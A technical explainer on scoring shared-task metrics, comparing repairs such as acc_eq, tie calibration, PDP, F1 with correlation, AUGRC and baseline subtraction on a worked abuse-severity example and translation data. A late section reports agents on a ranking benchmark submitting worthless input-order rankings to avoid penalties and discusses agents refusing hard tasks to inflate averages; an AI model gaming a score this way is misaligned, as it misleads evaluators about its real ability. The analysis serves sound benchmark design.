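An organiser can repair a faulty metric in several ways, but every repair has a drawback, and some reintroduce an old fault in a new form. The earlier example of ten messages, four harmless and six abusive with severities from 1 to 6, shows how the repairs differ. System A marks all six abusive messages as abusive but swaps three pairs of neighbours in the severity ranking, B marks only the mildest and the worst, and C marks nothing. A rank correlation over predicted positives gives A 0.83, B 1.00 and C no score.

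### Scoring every message

The simplest repair is to stop filtering. The organiser correlates the grades of all ten messages and gives every unmarked message a grade of 0. Tied messages share their average rank, so the four harmless messages have rank 2.5 in the gold ranking and in A's. The eight messages that B left unmarked all have rank 4.5. Pearson's formula on these ranks gives

$$\rho_A = \frac{74.5}{77.5} = 0.96 \qquad \rho_B = \frac{22.5}{\sqrt{77.5 \times 40.5}} = 0.40$$

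B's four misses now lower its score, because B ranked them level with harmless messages. C still has no score, because its ten equal grades are a constant prediction. The organiser therefore still needs a fallback value.

The drawback is that detection far outweighs grading in the score. The next table compares systems that mark exactly the right messages and differ only in how they order them. The last column uses a larger test set of 100 messages, including 10 abusive ones of different severities.

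| Order of the abusive messages | ρ with 6 abusive of 10 | ρ with 10 abusive of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| All given the same grade | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| Random (average) | 0.77 | 0.996 |
| Exactly reversed | 0.55 | 0.993 |

With ten messages, a system that grades severity exactly backwards still beats B. With a hundred, the scores for perfect and reversed grading differ by only 0.007, so the contest would hardly measure grading, which is its purpose.

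Organisers can also ask for a grade for every message, marked or not. A system like C can then report its grades for messages below its threshold, as the HausaNLP entry in Mu-SHROOM did. A team could still submit the same grade for every message, so the metric still needs the fallback.

### Giving credit for correct ties

The tie-aware pairwise accuracy of Deutsch and colleagues, written acc$_{eq}$, is the share of pairs on which a system agrees with the gold grades, ties included. It needs no fallback. As in the formula for $\tau_b$, $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of pairs in the same and in opposite order, and $T_h$ and $T_m$ are the numbers tied only in the gold grades and only in the system's. The new term, $T_{hm}$, is the number tied in both:

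$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

The denominator is the number of pairs, which is 45 for ten messages:

| System | Same order | Opposite order | Tied only by the system | Tied in both | acc$_{eq}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 42/45 = 0.93 |
| B | 13 | 4 | 22 | 6 | 19/45 = 0.42 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 39 | 6 | 6/45 = 0.13 |

A's only errors are its three swapped pairs. B ties 28 pairs of unmarked messages, but only the six pairs of harmless messages are real ties. B also ranks the mildest abusive message above four worse ones that it missed. C gets credit only for the six real ties.

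C's low score depends on abuse being common. A system that gives every message the same rating gets a score equal to the share of gold pairs that are tied. If 10 of 100 messages are abusive, each with a different severity, the 90 harmless ones make 4,005 tied pairs out of 4,950, so a system that marks nothing as abusive scores 0.81. If a share $\pi$ of the messages is abusive, that system scores roughly $(1-\pi)^2$.

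Now suppose another system finds all ten abusive messages and orders them perfectly, but also flags twelve harmless messages, giving each a different grade that is milder than any it gives to real abuse. It correctly orders all 45 pairs of abusive messages and all 900 pairs of an abusive and a harmless message. The 78 harmless messages it doesn't flag make 3,003 correct ties. Its score is 3,948/4,950, or 0.80, slightly below the system that marked nothing. Because abusive messages are rare, the metric again favors a system that detects nothing, just as always predicting "no tornado" beat Finley's forecasts.

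Random grades are a better trivial strategy than a constant grade when less than a third of the gold pairs are tied. If a share $t$ of the pairs is tied, a constant grade scores $t$, while distinct random grades get half of the other pairs right on average and score $(1-t)/2$. On the ten messages, random grades average 0.43 and narrowly beat B.

### Tie calibration and its critics

In translation contests, many auto-raters, the programs that grade translations, output long decimals that rarely match exactly, so they would be wrong on almost every pair that the human raters tied. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added tie calibration, which treats two grades as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold $\epsilon$. The organiser tries many thresholds for each auto-rater and keeps the one that gives the highest acc$_{eq}$ on the test set.

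Calibration can change the score a lot. In the example with twelve false alarms, suppose the abusive messages have grades of 1 to 10 and the false alarms have grades between 0.1 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 ties every false alarm with the harmless messages, which raises the score from 0.80 to 1.00. The higher score is too generous if the system will flag those twelve messages to a moderator.

A wide enough threshold also ties every pair, so a calibrated score should never fall below that of an auto-rater that gives every translation the same score. Weak auto-raters therefore get similar scores near that minimum. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) lists scores for English–German translation at WMT 2024. Two auto-raters that never see the translation got 0.429, while BLEU, the old standard that counts matching words, got 0.431.

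Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) showed in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that calibration favours auto-raters with decimal grades, because a threshold can turn near-ties into ties but can't separate equal grades. To test the effect, they added tiny random amounts to the grades from GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, two auto-raters that give a limited set of distinct grades. The noise was too small to reverse the order of any two different grades, so it only broke ties at random and added no information about the translations.

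They then removed pairs from a Chinese–English test set to vary the share of human ties. When ties were scarce, the noisy versions did much better than the originals. With no human ties at all, noisy GEMBA-MQM would have come second and the original second to last. Noise helps because a wrongly tied pair always counts as an error, while a random guess is right half the time. If ties are common, calibration can largely undo the noise, so a team risks little by adding it.

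Calibrating the thresholds on separate data doesn't solve the problem. Perrella and colleagues set aside a fifth of the test data for choosing them and varied the share of ties in that fifth. The ranking changed with that share, and auto-raters with decimal grades dropped in the ranking when the share was far from that in the remaining test data. Perrella and colleagues still prefer calibrating on separate data to calibrating on the test set, and they suggest studying fixed ranges of grades that count as ties for every auto-rater.

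WMT kept calibrating, and this bias may have contributed to a result in 2025 that surprised the organisers. General-purpose language models were among the best at ranking whole translation systems but did badly on individual segments, where chrF, which counts matching strings of characters, came near the top. Lavie and colleagues suggest that harder source texts, longer segments and a wider range of languages may have played a part. Their figures suggest that ties may also have contributed. The auto-rater that is given only the source sentence can't distinguish between translations, so its score of 0.193 means that about 19% of human pairs were tied. Random decimals would have averaged about 0.40, but Claude 4 scored 0.352. It can't have been grading at random, because it was in the second-highest group at ranking whole systems, with 0.833, so it probably gave many translations the same round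 number.

Llama 4 Maverick's score of 0.176 is harder to explain because it is below the constant's score, which calibration should prevent. Missing or unreadable grades are one possible cause.

Dilanni and Deutsch criticise acc$_{eq}$ for a different reason, although Deutsch helped devise it. It gives a pair of translations that differ by one minor error the same weight as a pair in which one is unusable. On English–German data from 2023 that people had graded three times, acc$_{eq}$ ranked the second and third rounds of human grades 5th and 8th among the auto-raters. It also ranked one auto-rater 6th of 26 on the 2024 data, even though that program is given the translation without the source and so can assess fluency but not accuracy.

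Their alternative, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), correlates the differences between grades. With $x_{gi}$ for the system's grade and $y_{gi}$ for the gold grade of item $i$ in group $g$, it is

$$\text{PDP} = \frac{\sum_g \sum_{i,j} (x_{gi} - x_{gj})(y_{gi} - y_{gj})}{\sqrt{\sum_g \sum_{i,j} (x_{gi} - x_{gj})^2 \; \sum_g \sum_{i,j} (y_{gi} - y_{gj})^2}}$$

PDP compares only items within the same group but adds up all groups before dividing. It ranked the two rounds of human grades 1st and 2nd, and the fluency judge 16th. However, one extreme grade can distort it.

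With a single group, PDP equals Pearson's correlation over all items. If A's grades for the six abusive messages are 2, 1, 4, 3, 6 and 5, and B's two grades are 1 and 6, A scores 0.94 and B scores 0.57. C scores 0 because Dilanni and Deutsch assign that score when all predicted differences are zero.

Adding up before dividing also keeps a group with constant grades in the calculation, which reduces the gain from submitting a constant but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the earlier system, with correlations of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.10 in English, Spanish and Finnish, is scored on equally many messages in each language, with equally spread grades. Its PDP is 0.50 if the team submits real grades throughout. Submitting a constant for Finnish raises PDP to 1.4/√6, or 0.57, because this removes the team's noisy Finnish grades from the denominator. Submitting a constant for Spanish as well lowers it to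 0.46. Averaging the three correlations, with undefined ones counted as 0, doesn't reward a constant in this way.

### Scoring detection and grading separately

An organiser can also accept that finding abuse and grading it are different skills, and publish F1 beside a correlation over the gold positives. Here, any abusive message that a system missed gets a grade of 0:

| System | F1 | ρ over gold positives | Product |
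|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| C | 0 | undefined | 0, with a fallback of 0 |

B's perfect correlation has dropped to 0.17 because B ranked the mildest abusive message above four worse ones. F1 doesn't measure grading and the correlation doesn't count false alarms, but readers can see both weaknesses by looking at both columns. This makes the pair a good default for two-part tasks, though there may be no single winner, because one team can lead on detection and another on grading.

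Multiplying the detection and grading scores gives a single ranking but hides each system's strengths and weaknesses. A product of 0.36 could come from 0.9 and 0.4, in either order, or from 0.6 twice. A system with excellent detection and weak grading would suit a moderation team that reads every flagged message anyway, but one with the opposite strengths would not.

Multiplying F1 by the correlation ρ also rewards a lower F1 when ρ is negative. A system with a ρ of −0.2 scores −0.18 if its F1 is 0.9, but −0.02 if its F1 is 0.1. The organiser can prevent this by setting negative correlations to 0 before multiplying.

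The product should not use the correlation over predicted positives, because multiplication would then reduce the reward for marking only two messages without removing it. B would get 1.00 × 0.50 = 0.50, which is below A's 0.83 but above the score of a system that finds all six messages and grades them with a ρ of 0.4.

WMT combines the two skills differently in its task on marking translation errors, where systems highlight each mistranslated passage and label the error as minor or major. In 2025, WMT scored systems by character-level F1, with half credit for a correctly located error with the wrong label. The best entry averaged 13.5%, while a second human annotator averaged 47.5% on the 14 language pairs that had one. Readers can't tell from this score alone how much the systems lost through wrong locations and how much through wrong labels.

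For 2026, WMT planned an F-score that also weights each error by severity, 1 for a major error and 0.25 for a minor one, so missing a major error counts four times as much as missing a minor one. Weighting the abusive messages by their severity would similarly distinguish between systems that mark only two of them. The two messages B marked carry 7 of the 21 severity points, so its recall is 0.33 and its F-score is 0.50. A system that marked the two worst messages would have 11 points and an F-score of 0.69. The weights are a judgement about how much worse one error is than another, and different weights could change the ranking.

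Separate scores can also expose a useless file that does well on one of them. WMT converts the errors a team marks into entries for two other tasks, unless the team opts out. Each translation gets a grade of 100 minus 10 points per major error and 2.5 per minor one, and each segment without a marked error gets the label "error-free". A file with no marked errors therefore gives every translation a grade of 100 and every segment the label "error-free". This is a trivial submission in all three tasks, but it has no recall in the error-marking task, whatever fallbacks the other two use.

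### Reporting coverage or requiring a minimum

Organisers who want to keep the correlation over predicted positives can report coverage beside it. Coverage here is the share of abusive messages that a system graded, which is the same as recall. A has a correlation of 0.83 at 100% coverage, B has 1.00 at 33%, and C has no score at 0%. Readers can see from B's low coverage that they shouldn't trust its score, but a leaderboard sorted by correlation still puts B first.

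Requiring a minimum coverage turns the warning into a rule. Teams can still drop items until they reach the minimum, so its level matters. A minimum of 50% disqualifies B, but A can still get 1.00 by unmarking three messages, one from each swapped pair. With a minimum of two thirds, A has to keep at least four messages, and no choice of four or more beats the 0.83 it gets with all six. Another test set might need a different minimum. Any minimum also means that one more missed message can disqualify a system that was just above it.

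### Scoring the whole curve

In research on selective classification, a classifier gives each answer a confidence value and withholds answers below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate too, so the organiser can score the whole curve of error against coverage instead of choosing a single coverage level.

The result depends on the denominator, as Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) explain in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Let $\ell_i$ be the error on item $i$ (1 if wrong, 0 if right), $g_i$ the confidence, $\tau$ the threshold and $N$ the number of items. The usual measure, selective risk, divides by the number of accepted answers, while their generalised risk divides by all items:

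$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i \, [g_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i [g_i \ge \tau]} \qquad \text{generalised risk} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \ell_i \, [g_i \ge \tau]$$

The square brackets equal 1 when the condition inside them holds and 0 otherwise. Selective risk is useful to a patient who has received an accepted diagnosis and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. Traub and colleagues argue against averaging it over thresholds, because at high confidence it divides by very few answers and so gives errors there too much weight.

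Ten answers with a single error show the difference. The table gives the area under each curve, averaged over the ten coverage levels, and lower is better:

| Confidence rank of the one wrong answer | Area under selective risk | Area under generalised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.193 | 0.09 |
| Ninth | 0.021 | 0.02 |
| Lowest | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Moving the error from first to second place improves the selective-risk area by 0.10, while moving it from ninth to tenth improves it by about 0.01. The generalised-risk area improves by 0.01 in both cases. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of computing confidence on six datasets, and switching from one area to the other substantially changed the rankings on five of the datasets.

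At any one threshold, generalised risk has a familiar flaw, since a system that withholds every answer has a risk of zero. The average over the whole curve removes it because the curve ends at full coverage, where every answer counts. In the limit of many items, the area under the generalised risk coverage curve (AUGRC) is

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\,\text{acc}\,(1 - \text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{acc})^2$$

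Here acc is the accuracy at full coverage, and AUROC$_f$ is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. The result ranges from 0 for a perfect system to 0.5 for one that is always wrong.

On the yes-or-no decisions for the ten messages, accuracy is 1.0 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. If the confidence values carry no information, AUROC$_f$ is 0.5 and the area is half the error rate, which gives 0 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.30 for C. If B's confidence is lowest on the four messages it missed, its area falls to 0.08. The metric therefore rewards B for assigning low confidence to the messages it missed, but still counts them in its score.

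Every system has to supply an answer and a confidence value for every item, which some systems can't easily do. If the error is a plain error rate, rare positives again favour marking nothing. On the test set with 10 abusive messages among 100, marking nothing has an area of 0.05, which is better than the 0.06 that the system with twelve false alarms gets if its confidence values are uninformative. With AUGRC, an organiser can give a missed message a larger error than a false alarm. An organiser could also plot a correlation against coverage, but at low coverage the correlations would be over two or three items and mostly luck.

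### Giving missing output the worst value

Scoring a missing ranking as −1 removes any incentive to leave one out and puts C last. It doesn't affect B, whose correlation is defined and equals 1.00, unless the organiser also treats an incomplete ranking as missing.

*Science Prediction Universe*, the benchmark in which AI agents rank experiments, does both and also forbids ties. B would have to rank all ten messages or get −1, and a constant prediction would be invalid. A would have to put the harmless messages in some order, which would lower its score from 0.96 to 0.93. When the gold values have ties, even a perfect strict ranking scores slightly below 1. This happens on 33 of the benchmark's 100 public tasks, and on one of them the maximum is 0.956.

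The rule had a much larger effect on models that declined to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56 of the public tasks, because its provider's safety classifier flagged them as biological risks. On the 44 that remained it averaged 0.491. If an agent completes a share $k$ of the tasks with an average of $r$, and every other task scores −1, its overall average is

$$k\,r - (1 - k) = 0.44 \times 0.491 - 0.56 = -0.34$$

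The published score for Opus 5.5 is −0.329, probably because a few refused runs had already left a file that the grader accepted. Claude Fable 5.1, which refused 69 tasks, scored −0.537, and the two models finished last. Under this rule, an agent that completes fewer than half of the tasks has a negative average even if its rankings are perfect. Opus 5.5 would have averaged about 0.22 if it had submitted a random ranking for each task it refused.

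The rule therefore penalises an honest refusal more than a worthless guess, which creates the same incentive to guess as in question answering. In 22 runs, agents submitted worthless rankings that listed the experiments in their input order.

Formatting errors also distorted the scores. The grader rejected 94 files that had intact rankings but a wrong name or structure in the data format. With refusals excluded but rejected files still scored −1, Claude Opus 5 came ninth, averaging 0.170 over the public and private tasks. It rose to second when the researchers recovered the rankings. The recovered rankings were no worse than the valid ones, so the −1 penalty reflected the agents' file formatting more than their predictions.

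For their main analysis, the researchers excluded refusals and reported the number of scored tasks beside each average. They also published averages that count every missing or rejected file as −1. They reported both because readers need them for different purposes. A laboratory choosing an agent for daily use needs to know that one of the candidates refuses most biology tasks, whereas someone studying scientific judgement wants to know how good that agent's rankings are when it produces them.

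An average over completed tasks has the old weakness, since an agent could refuse whatever it finds hard. The researchers dealt with this in three ways. They estimated an average for each agent that allows for which tasks it completed. With $y_{tc}$ for the score of agent $c$ on task $t$, they fitted

$$y_{tc} = \mu_t + \alpha_c$$

where $\mu_t$ reflects how easy the task is and $\alpha_c$ how good the agent is. This adjustment lowered Opus 5.5 from 0.491 to 0.478, still the highest of the 13 configurations. It assumes that an agent's advantage is the same on all tasks, so it can't correct for an agent that refuses exactly the tasks it would be unusually bad at.

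The tasks Opus 5.5 refused were not clearly harder than the rest. The eleven other configurations scored only 0.023 lower on them than on the tasks it completed, a difference that could easily be chance. The result differed for Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which left no usable file on five tasks. The other configurations scored 0.178 higher on those five than on its remaining tasks.

Finally, they compared the 13 configurations on the 28 tasks that all of them had completed, 27 public and one private. Opus 5.5 again came first, and the same six configurations led. This comparison is the hardest to exploit by refusing tasks, because every score covers the same ones. But two configurations with low coverage reduced the number of shared tasks from 94 to 28, and 20 of those 28 are in materials science.

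Pairwise tests found no significant difference among the six leaders, so Opus 5.5's first place is uncertain under any of these averages. Its place in the top group is better supported, but only for the kinds of task it does not refuse.

### Subtracting the best trivial baseline

The last repair leaves the metric alone and changes its zero point. If $s$ is a system's score, $b$ the score of the best trivial baseline and 1 the highest possible score, the adjusted score is

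$$s' = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

A system that does no better than the baseline gets 0, and a perfect one still gets 1. The result depends on which baselines the organiser has thought of. The table applies the formula to acc$_{eq}$ on the ten messages:

| Baseline subtracted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| A constant (0.13) | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Random grades (0.43) | 0.88 | −0.02 | −0.53 |

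An organiser who subtracts only the constant would credit B with a third of the possible improvement, though random grades do slightly better than B.

The adjustment lowers scores sharply on translation data. Deutsch and colleagues report an acc$_{eq}$ of 0.605 for the best auto-rater in one comparison and 0.534 for a constant prediction, which leaves an adjusted score of 0.15. In the 2024 English–German results, the best auto-rater drops from 0.542 to 0.20, and BLEU drops from 0.431 to 0.004. BLEU's raw score is about four fifths of the best auto-rater's, but its adjusted score shows that it barely improves on giving every translation the same grade.

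Subtracting a baseline can't change the order of systems on a single test set, because it shifts and stretches all scores in the same way. B would still beat A on the correlation over predicted positives. On that metric, the best trivial strategy, marking two messages and swapping them if the first attempt fails, already scores 1.00, so the formula's denominator is zero. This result is useful because it shows that the metric can't measure anything better than a trivial strategy.

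The ranking can change when a contest averages adjusted scores over several test sets. Dividing by $1 - b$ gives more weight to test sets where the baseline is strong. If $b$ is 0.95 on one test set, a gain of 0.01 there counts as 0.2, so a few lucky items could decide the contest. Organisers can limit this by combining the test sets before they adjust, or by printing the baseline as an ordinary row in the table.

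The next table shows which faults each repair closes:

| Repair | B no longer beats A | Marking nothing gets a low score | Still low when positives are rare | A constant can't remove a group from an average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score every item, unmarked at 0 | Yes | With a fallback | With a fallback | With a fallback |
| acc$_{eq}$ | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| PDP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it can still raise the score |
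| F1 beside ρ over gold positives | Yes | Yes, on F1 | Yes, on F1 | With a fallback |
| Minimum coverage | If it is high enough | Yes, by exclusion | Yes, by exclusion | If a constant counts as missing |
| AUGRC | Yes | Yes | Only if misses cost more | Yes |
| −1 for missing output | If every item needs a rank | Yes | Yes | If ties are invalid |
| Subtract the best baseline | No | Only if the metric is defined | Yes, 0 or below | No |
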